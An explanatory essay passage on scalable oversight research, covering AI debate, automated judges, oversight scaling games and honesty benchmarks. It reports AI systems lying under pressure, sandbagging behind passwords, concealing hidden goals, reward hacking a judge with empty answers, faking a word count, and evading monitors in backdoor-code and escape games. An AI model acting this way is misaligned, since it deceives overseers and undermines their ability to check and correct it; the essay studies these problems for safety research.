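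A judge who picks the true answer from a pair 57.6% of the time picks the false one 42.4% of the time, so the verdict multiplies the odds that an answer is true by about 1.4. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 65.3% and the multiplier to 1.9. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Among judges who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, for a multiplier of 3, but they made up only 28% of the judges. Developers who used only these verdicts would get better evidence, but on fewer outputs.

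Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. That would explain why Khan's judges benefited so much, and perhaps why most of Carro's language-model judges did not, since they probably knew the relevant facts already. Debate can also give judges bad reasons to choose an answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative styles of argument shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

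Both experiments used only questions that experts can answer, and the researchers measured accuracy against answers they already knew. For questions that no expert can answer, they would need another source of ground truth, such as the outcome of a future event or a proof that a program can check. The results therefore show how well debate helps people who know less than experts. Applying them to people judging systems that know more than any expert requires a further assumption.

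### Long arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even an unbiased judge could be misled by a long argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a case containing a mistake that neither debater can locate.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a new type of bridge cable will last 50 years. It divides the cable into 1,000 sections and estimates the wear on each. The estimates all look plausible and together imply that the cable will last, but one is far too low. The honest debater has learned from many failure records that such cables break within ten years, so it knows that at least one estimate is wrong, but it can't tell which because checking each section takes a month of laboratory tests. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know which one is wrong either, since it can generate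 many plausible arguments and keep one that supports its claim.

The judge can pay for one test and asks the honest debater to choose which section to test. The debater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the flawed section. If it chooses any other section, the test confirms the estimate, and the dishonest debater appears to have won. Even 100 tests would find the flaw only 10% of the time.

Dividing the argument into smaller parts does not help here because the honest system cannot tell which half contains the mistake, as it always could in the example of the 1,024 payments. Nor can the judge solve the problem by distrusting long arguments. If all 1,000 estimates were right, a dishonest opponent could claim that one was wrong without saying which, and the judge would see the same kind of debate.

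### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way around this. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each smaller claim is true, not find the false one. The prover then argues that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

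In the cable example, the estimator could give every section's estimate a 99.9% chance of being right. If mistakes in different sections are independent, the chance that all 1,000 estimates are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The estimator has cast serious doubt on the conclusion without knowing where the mistake is. If a dishonest prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, it has no good reply, because 99.9% is a reasonable probability for any section it might choose.

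Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. In earlier versions of debate, a dishonest debater could, with little computation, produce an argument that an honest one would need an impossible amount of computation to refute.

The most important assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion. The cable argument is unstable because the conclusion fails if a single section fails. Suppose an honest prover makes the same argument and all 1,000 estimates are right. The estimator can again answer 99.9% for each and reduce the probability of the conclusion to 37%. The prover can object only that each probability should be 100%, and a judge can't detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

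A stable argument might instead rest on 1,000 separate tests of the cable, of which only 600 need to be sound. If the estimator gives each test a 99.9% chance of being sound, the conclusion remains almost certain. The protocol therefore makes more outputs checkable when their supporting arguments can survive a few mistakes. It does not help with a correct answer that can be justified only by a long chain of steps that must all be right, unless somebody finds a more robust argument. It is still unknown how many important questions have robust arguments.

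The judge still has to decide the smallest claims in a debate. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. Using several judges could reduce this risk, but only if they do not all make the same errors.

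## Automated judges overseeing stronger models

People have time to check only a small share of what AI systems produce, so developers also use language models as judges. An automated judge can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, and developers can upgrade it whenever a better model becomes available. But upgrades keep oversight effective only if judges improve at least as fast as the systems they oversee.

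*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure this. It treats oversight as a game between two language models, in which one, the Houdini, tries to get something past the other, the Guard. The researchers paired models of different ability to see how the Guard's chance of winning changes with the capability gap.

### Separate ratings for overseeing and evading

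Engels and colleagues convert the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rank players. In each game, a model has one rating as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H. The Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins 50% of the time, one rated 200 points higher wins 76%, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

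The researchers then compare these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they use its rating on Chatbot Arena. They expect three phases. Below some threshold g1, a model cannot really play the game, and a little more general ability makes no difference. Between g1 and a second threshold g2, its rating in the game rises in a straight line:

E(g) = E(g1) + α(g − g1),

where g is the model's general rating and the slope α is the number of points it gains in the game for each point of general ability. Above g2, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so its rating stays level.

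They first tried this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings followed the three phases, though some weaker models deviated. Once models had found the winning strategy, greater general ability no longer helped.

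### Debate, Mafia, code review and a role-play

The four oversight games gave different patterns.

| Game | The Guard's task | Guards' gain from general ability | Houdinis' gain from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading a debate | Clear | None |
| Mafia | Find the impostor in a group | Larger than the Houdinis' | Smaller than the Guards' |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | Small | Large |
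| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Clear | Almost none |

In Debate, stronger judges chose the correct side more often on three of the four question sets, and stronger debaters were no better at fooling them. These results are encouraging, but the set-up makes the second one likely. Both debaters count as the Houdini, so a stronger Houdini argues both the true and the false side better. Stronger judges may also have known more of the answers beforehand, so their improvement doesn't show how much the debates helped. In earlier experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat answering directly when nothing was hidden from the judge.

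In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one secret enemy, who eliminates a player each night. Each day, the players discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. Greater general ability improved both detection and deception, but improved detection more.

Backdoor Code had the opposite pattern. The Houdini hides unwanted behaviour in a working program, and the Guard reviews the program. Stronger Houdinis won more often, mainly because weaker ones often failed to make the hidden behaviour work. When it did work, stronger Houdinis were no more likely to escape detection. The steep rise in win rate therefore reflects programming skill more than stealth, and it should level off once nearly every attempt works. The hidden behaviour was often obvious to people, so the game provides little evidence about flaws that experts would struggle to find.

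Wargames is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides at the end whether the AI escaped, so the only ground truth is the narrator's judgment. The narrator also included a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot website, in 12% of the transcripts. Engels and colleagues point out that describing an escape in a role-play is very different from carrying one out.

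### Promoting each overseen model to overseer

A Guard might oversee a much stronger model indirectly, through nested oversight. A trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the Guard for the next, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to a model's ratings as both Guard and Houdini, so both slopes are 1. The target is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, but the first Guard's rating as a Guard equals the target's rating as a Houdini, so the task-specific gap is 0. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time.

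A third model, halfway between the first Guard and the target in general ability, can serve as an intermediate step. As a Houdini, it is 200 points weaker than the target, so the first Guard beats it 76% of the time. Once promoted to Guard, it is 200 points better in that role than the first, so it beats the target 76% of the time. Both steps succeed with probability 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%.

If the target instead starts with a task-specific lead of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each Guard is 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time, so both succeed 6% of the time. In this example, extra steps help only if a Guard has an advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, since otherwise they mostly add chances to fail. Even in the favourable case, a third step would slightly lower the overall chance of success, to 56%. Wider gaps in general ability make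 more steps worthwhile, up to about one for every 174 points when the game heavily favours Guards.

Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to their four games, choosing the best number of steps for each. For a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate's rate is much higher mainly because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In Wargames, general ability helped Guards but hardly helped Houdinis, so the low rate must mean that the Guards started far behind.

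These figures are rough extrapolations. The 14 models in the study had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The estimates assume that the straight lines continue beyond that range. The researchers also ran only single steps, and real steps may affect one another. For example, a flaw that the first overseer misses could make the next overseer less reliable.

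The calculation also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy when its overseer wins. Finding the impostor in a game of Mafia does not make the impostor a reliable overseer. Someone would still have to use the Guard's findings to correct the stronger model and then confirm that the correction worked, and none of the games test these steps.

Small failure rates would also add up if developers repeated the process for each generation of models. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this risk as a half-life, the time until the chance of having had no failures drops to 50%. With a 10% chance of failure per generation, that chance falls below 50% by the seventh generation.

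### How many expert labels a judge can replace

Developers can measure a judge's false-pass rate only if they have ground truth for some outputs, usually from experts. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked how much expert labelling an automated judge can save when developers estimate a new model's accuracy.

High agreement with experts, which developers often cite to defend a judge, doesn't show that the judge catches wrong answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time but has a false-pass rate of 100%. Dorner and colleagues show that when leading models differ by only a few percentage points, a judge might need more than 99% agreement on every model to guarantee the correct ranking.

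A better approach is to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Experts label a small random sample of n outputs, the judge grades that sample and N others, and the estimate is

(judge's average score on the N others) + (experts' average score − judge's average score on the sample).

Suppose the judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. On a separate sample of 200, it approves 82% while the experts approve 72%. Subtracting the 10-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 70%. This estimate is right on average, even if the judge is poor, but it can be imprecise because the sample is small.

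The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Using the judge is equivalent to multiplying the number of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, ρ² is at most one half. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels a developer needs, for example from 1,000 to 500, however many outputs it grades.

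The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the judge makes 10 mistakes in grading them. If the judge accepts five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, only half of its ten rejections are justified. With its verdicts, each expert label is then worth about 1.25 labels without them. If the judge instead catches all ten wrong answers but rejects ten correct ones, each expert label is worth 1.8.

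In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the multiplier stayed below two except when leading models graded a much weaker one. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the multiplier stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

The limit does not apply when the judge is more accurate at judging than the model is at its task. According to a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 20. This could happen on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The theorem also applies to human judges, so replacing a few experts with many poorly informed people has the same problem.

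Both versions concern a model's average performance, so a developer may know that 70% of its answers are right without knowing which ones. Halving the number of labels also doesn't help with questions that no expert can label.

### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

If a judge grades by comparing a model's answers with its own, it will pass any mistake that it would make itself. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right, plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right, plus 15 more. The judge passes every wrong answer either model gives and marks a model down only where the model was right and the judge was wrong. It therefore gives A 95% and B 85%, although their true scores are 85% and 95%.

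Real models don't fit this example exactly, but Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers tend to make similar mistakes, and that better classifiers are usually right wherever worse ones are. They had Llama 3 70B, which correctly answers 79% of the questions on a standard knowledge test, grade ten leading models. The resulting ranking was badly out of order, though not fully reversed.

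*No Free Labels* used 1,200 human-graded responses to examine how judges perform on difficult questions. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the research, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them reference answers written by people greatly improved their agreement with human graders and reduced their tendency to favour their own outputs.

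*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the same pattern in more detail. Language models graded short factual answers, first from memory and then with web search results. On the PopQA question set, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, graded its own answers correctly only 44% of the time from memory, which is worse than tossing a coin. With search results, it was right 88% of the time. As in the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, the missing evidence existed, and supplying it made many more answers checkable.

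Their results also let us roughly compare judges from different model families. The table shows how often two judges of similar size graded correctly from memory.

| Question set | Qwen3-8B's answers: Qwen judge | Qwen3-8B's answers: Llama judge | Llama 70B's answers: Qwen judge | Llama 70B's answers: Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 77% | 78% | 72% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
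| PopQA | 44% | 68% | 61% | 64% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 68% | 65% | 64% |

The Llama judge was 6 to 24 points better at grading the Qwen model's answers. On a Llama model's answers, it was 3 points better on one set, equal on another and worse on the other two. This pattern would be expected if models share more mistakes with models from their own family. However, the comparison covers only one pair of families, and Badshah and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this.

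Combining several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three judges each wrongly pass 20% of bad answers, a majority vote passes about 10% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when their errors are identical. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) makes the same point about averaging judges' scores, and cites research in which panels of varied, smaller models reduced some of the problems. It also warns that a judge relying only on reference answers can reject correct answers that the references omit.

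### Rewards for empty answers

Some false passes are unrelated to the difficulty of the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many automated judges accepted responses that contained no answer, even when the judges had the correct answer. On a test covering many subjects, the average false-pass rate across ten such responses varied greatly between judges.

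| Judge | Average false-pass rate | Highest rate for any one response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

If a judge passes 66% of empty responses, its approval raises the odds that a response is a real answer by a factor of at most about 1.5, even if it accepts every correct one. Larger judges did not always make fewer such errors, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 wrongly passed only 9.0%.

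Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing short, empty responses because the judge kept rewarding them. Training had exposed the judge's mistakes without anybody looking for them, and the outputs that exploited those mistakes became dominant. A false-pass rate measured beforehand on ordinary answers would not have predicted this.

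Once the researchers knew about the problem, they fixed most of it fairly easily by adding 20,000 examples of empty responses to the 160,000 examples used to train a judge. The false-pass rate on the many-subject test fell to almost zero, although on a second test one retrained judge still passed some empty responses about 5% of the time. The smaller retrained judge agreed with human graders at least as well as before. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several attempts, did not reliably help. Retraining requires somebody to notice the failure, which was easy here because anyone reading the responses would have seen it immediately.

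### Judges that abstain

An automated judge can also abstain when its uncertainty is high. Badshah and colleagues designed a judge that does this while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. The judge first grades an answer from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches the web and grades the answer again. If its uncertainty is still too high, it abstains and leaves the answer for a person to review.

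To set the thresholds, the researchers run the judge on answers whose correctness they already know. They choose thresholds that let the judge give as many verdicts as possible, provided they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below the limit. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a limit of 5% requires 59 verdicts, since a judge with a true error rate of 5% would get 59 right in a row less than 5% of the time. A limit of 1% requires 299.

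The guarantee strictly covers only thresholds fixed in advance. Searching many pairs for the best one weakens it, so the researchers also report a more cautious version that corrects for the search. In their main tests, which used four judges, two models and four sets of questions, the average error rate never exceeded the limit.

The drawback is that the judge often gives no verdict. The table shows the share of answers that received a verdict from whichever of the four judges gave the most.

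| Question set | Qwen3-8B's answers: 10% error limit | Qwen3-8B's answers: 20% error limit | Llama 70B's answers: 10% error limit | Llama 70B's answers: 20% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 20% | 83% | 10% | 51% |
| PopQA | 89% | 100% | 7% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 30% | 86% | 11% | 53% |

With a limit of 5%, no judge gave verdicts on more than 21% of answers in any test. Judges abstained much more often when grading Llama 70B, the stronger of the two models. The judges had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, and better ones would probably give verdicts on more answers. Web searches already helped a great deal. On Natural Questions, with a limit of 20%, the Qwen3-8B judge gave verdicts on 7% of Qwen3-8B's answers without searching and 82% with searching.

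Developers still have to accept, reject or review the answers a judge abstains on. Rejecting them loses good answers along with bad ones, as with any output that an evaluator can't check. Even at the loose 20% limit, people would have to review about 4,700 out of 10,000 Llama 70B answers to HotpotQA questions. Abstention can also distort comparisons between models. Dorner and colleagues warn that if a judge's abstentions are related to how well a model performs, the remaining verdicts give a biased picture of that model.

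The limit also applies to false passes and false rejections combined. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a judge that approves everything has a 10% error rate, so it meets a 10% limit while passing every wrong answer. A developer who mainly cares about false passes could use the same statistical method to limit the share of approved answers that are wrong.

Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the model or the judge requires a new calibration. Each calibration needs more answers already known to be right or wrong, so the method cannot extend to questions that nobody can answer. The method also assumes that new answers resemble those in the calibration set. If developers train a model to satisfy the judge, every update changes the model's answers, so the earlier guarantee no longer covers them.

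## Testing honesty where the tester already knows the answer

Developers could train a system to be honest on questions they can check, and it might stay honest on questions they can't. If it did, the evaluator would still accept most of the falsehoods it couldn't check, but the system would produce few of them. Honesty training would then restrict the system's outputs far beyond what its evaluator can judge.

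In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, finds reason for hope in an experiment he ran with other researchers. They gave a model documents describing an invented type of AI with many bad habits, then trained the model to show some of those habits. It picked up the others without further training. Hubinger suggests doing the same with good traits, by teaching a model about all of them and training only those easiest to oversee.

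But developers could not assume that this had worked, because people overseeing a smarter system lack reliable ground truth, as Hubinger also stresses. If the system's honesty did not carry over, they might never find out, and so could not correct the training. In the experiment with the documents, the researchers had written the list, so they could confirm that the untrained habits had appeared.

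### Strong models trained on weak labels

An early test of this kind of generalisation used weak models in place of human evaluators. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

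(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A strong model that only imitated the weak model would recover none of it.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. With an added training term that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. The strong model had no other source of correct labels, so it must have drawn on what it had already learned. This supports the hope that an evaluator only has to indicate the task, and the system can use its own knowledge to do it.

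The results were much worse on reward modelling, the task closest to judging whether an output is helpful. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people.

They also gave two reasons why their test may be easier than the real problem. A strong model has probably learned little about the typical mistakes of a small model, but a future system will know a lot about people and could more easily learn to imitate them, as the human simulator does in the SmartVault problem. The strong models had also read text by people who knew the right answers, and nobody has written comparable text about things that no person knows.

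Later research has not closed the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on correct ones. It adds that when new examples differ from familiar ones, the weak model's errors grow, and confidently wrong labels can ruin the strong model's training. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the weak and strong models differ only in size, and the researchers warn that future systems may also differ from their supervisors in reasoning and planning.

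Researchers still disagree about why strong models outperform their supervisors. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), some explanations rely on the strong model's greater capacity, some on constraints in its training, and others on stopping training before it learns the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns that too much training makes the strong model fit its supervisor's mistakes. If early stopping is an important part of the explanation, developers would again have to choose when to stop without knowing the correct answers.

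*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) measures how many of the strong model's remaining errors are confident mistakes on questions where the weak model was uncertain. It calls these "blind-spot deception", although a confident mistake may be sincere. Distinguishing lies from sincere mistakes requires evidence about what the model believes.

### Telling a lie from an error

*The MASK Benchmark* tests for lying by asking a model about the same fact in two ways. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for example by asking for a press statement or grant proposal in which the truth would be inconvenient. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally. If the model gives the same answer to all the neutral prompts, the researchers treat that answer as its belief and count a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie.

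The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, so the proposition that it was above 5% is true. A model could respond to this proposition in four ways.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes |

In the last row, the model says something true but contradicts its own belief, so MASK counts the statement as a lie.

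The researchers ask the neutral question three times and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers conflict, the model has no settled belief on that point and cannot have lied about it. An automated judge identifies which version of the proposition each response supports, and a program compares the results. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automated verdicts matched the human ones 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models' scores should be treated with caution.

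People wrote the pressure prompts, because automatically generated ones were poor and repetitive. The prompts avoid obvious fiction, such as a request to say the Moon is made of cheese, because a model that complies isn't deceiving anyone. They also avoid claims of new evidence, which might change the model's belief. The benchmark covers only false statements, so a model can do well on it while misleading people through omission or emphasis, as models did in the experiment by Giannouris and colleagues.

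The full set has 1,500 examples. The researchers keep 500 of them private to detect models that have been fitted to the public ones. Of the ten leading models whose lying rates the paper lists, Grok 2 lied most often (on 63.0% of examples) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (on 26.6%).

As a further check, the researchers asked GPT-4o, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had lied in its earlier answers. Its replies agreed with the benchmark 83.6% of the time.

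Greater scale made models more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The negative correlation probably exaggerates the problem, because larger models answer the neutral questions more consistently and so have more settled beliefs to contradict, while a small model with inconsistent answers is scored as not lying. A post about *The MASK Benchmark* therefore claims only that honesty does not improve with scale.

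A reader of that post also objected that the honesty score, which is 100% minus the lying rate, counts evasive answers as honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%, but no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest on more than 46% of examples, so at least 27 points of Claude's score come from evasions, refusals and cases without a settled belief.

### Scores for newer models

More recent models often do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of one of Anthropic's reports, gives MASK honesty scores of 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, but only about 45% for the coding model it assesses. Not all researchers define the score the same way, so comparisons between reports are rough.

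Progress has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless.

Developers can also raise scores by pushing a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used this method to raise the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%. The gains were largest when the model was lying about facts it knew or had been given, and smaller for less familiar cases such as invented statistics. In this experiment, at least, some honesty carried over to new kinds of question, but less than the average score suggests.

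It is unclear how well MASK scores predict behaviour outside the benchmark. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' scores with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception and found no statistically significant relationship, but 12 models are too few to rule one out. Winning also requires skill, so a model could be willing to deceive and still lose.

### Five kinds of concealed knowledge

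In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested more directly whether honesty carries over. They used five settings to look for methods that make a model more honest or detect its lies without using the correct answers for the test.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Misstates facts when given a role that encourages lying | It states them correctly without the pressure |
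| Harm Pressure | Gives wrong multiple-choice answers when the user seems to intend harm | It answers the same questions correctly when the user asks neutrally |
| Password Lock | Solves mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them at least 75% of the time with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follows encrypted instructions but denies knowing about them | It obeys new instructions in the same code |
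| Auditing Game | Pursues a hidden goal and denies having one | Some unusual prompts lead it to reveal the goal |

The first two settings use Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Anthropic released it. The other three use Claude models that researchers trained to conceal something. The Auditing Game model comes from the research that Hubinger describes.

The evidence is weakest for Password Lock and the Auditing Game. A password-locked model might believe its wrong answers when the password is missing. The researchers tested this by having the model continue the conversation as the user. In that role, it pointed out an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, but also after 40% of its correct ones. An admission therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is wrong by only about 1.9. In the Auditing Game, the model would have to know about its own goal, and it is hard to establish how well any model knows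 its own goals.

Wang and colleagues count any statement the model believes to be false as a lie, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. They do so because these are exactly the falsehoods that somebody could in principle detect using only the model itself. No honesty technique can reveal a mistake if the model believes it is true.

Their main rule forbids task-specific supervision, so the methods could not use correct answers to the test questions, labelled examples of lies from the five settings, or the key to the encrypted instructions. The methods could use unrelated material, such as general facts labelled true or false. The researchers knew the answers when they scored the results, but they tried to give each method only the information a developer would have about a question nobody could answer.

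The most successful method was further training on examples of honesty. The researchers generated about 10,000 sets of instructions that would lead a model to mislead people, and paired questions with honest responses. In one example, the instructions tell a car-repair assistant to play down dangerous faults, and the model learns to admit that it has deceptive goals when the user asks. In another, it learns to admit that its earlier reassurance about grinding brakes was false.

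This raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated code, instructions or web text had much less effect, so the improvement did not simply come from the models forgetting how they had learned to lie.

Results varied widely across the tests behind this average. With the best combination, honesty reached about 80% or more in MASK, Harm Pressure and Secret Side Constraint. The MASK result is weak evidence of generalisation because the honesty examples resemble MASK's prompts. Secret Side Constraint is a better test because the model had to reveal information that an overseer without the key could not read. In Password Lock, the best method recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. The Auditing Game was the hardest, with honesty rates of 36% after honesty training and 10%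 with prompting alone.

Progress on detecting lies was slower. Wang and colleagues measured how often detectors rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response, so a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Asking the model to assess its own response scored 0.82 on average, and asking a model trained for honesty scored 0.88. Adjusting activations scored only 0.54, and probes for truth did so poorly in early tests that the researchers stopped working on them.

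Even a fairly good detector can be hard to use when lies are rare. The detectors flagged about 5% of ordinary responses in most settings, though some of those responses did contain mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 responses are lies, and that a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of the honest responses. It would flag 575 responses, and only 14% of those would be lies.

Asking the model about its own responses worked fairly well even when researchers had trained it to lie, because it often admitted the falsehood in a different context. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that consistent lying does not easily arise by default. But they made little effort to build models that would keep up a lie in every context, which would be the hardest to catch.

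### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

A developer can also ask for honesty in a separate output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report on each of its answers. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that has cheated on a task can admit it without losing reward for the answer.

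In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence that has only 11 words, apparently to satisfy a careless grader. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement. The confession makes the output easier to check, since a reader who would never have counted the words now knows to count them.

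Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the 

share of violations it failed to admit is higher. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 11% of its violations. OpenAI says almost all of the missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A confession that misses a violation for these reasons may be honest, but it doesn't warn users about the violation.

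Training for confessions does not require labels showing whether the model obeyed. OpenAI's theory is that a true account, supported by evidence, is usually easier to produce than an invented one that would satisfy the judge. The researchers tested this by having a weaker model judge both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse while the judge rated them more highly, as in the experiments on training for human approval. But the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations.

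This is some of the best evidence that a model can remain honest even when its evaluator is weak. But the method still depends on the judge understanding the confession. If the judge can't understand a fault even after an explanation, it may mark a true confession as wrong, and training would then discourage the model from making it. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. The method also does not prevent the faults it reveals.

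### Carrying the results over to unanswerable questions

Scoring all of these experiments required known answers. Burns and colleagues needed them to measure how much of the gap a model had recovered, and OpenAI needed an evaluator stronger than the one used in training. Wang and colleagues gave their automated scorer the hidden facts, such as the decoded instructions.

MASK seems to be an exception, because its honesty score compares two of the model's answers and does not use the ground truth. Researchers could therefore calculate the score on questions that nobody can answer. But a model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would count as honest. Testers could spot and investigate a false answer about poverty rates, but on a question beyond human knowledge they would see only that the model was consistent. A human simulator would easily pass such a test by always giving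 the answer that people would believe.

Researchers also need known answers to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues compared their results with the correct answers many times while improving their techniques, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. A developer facing unanswerable questions would have to choose a method that worked on answerable ones and hope that the methods ranked the same way on both.

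The results carry over to questions the tester cannot check only if a system's honesty does not depend on whether somebody could catch it lying. Rewards on checkable questions cannot ensure this by themselves, as the SmartVault argument showed. The system must also be able to express knowledge that people lack. The experiments did not test this ability, because the models concealed facts that people already had words for, such as the contents of an instruction or the answer to a mathematics problem.

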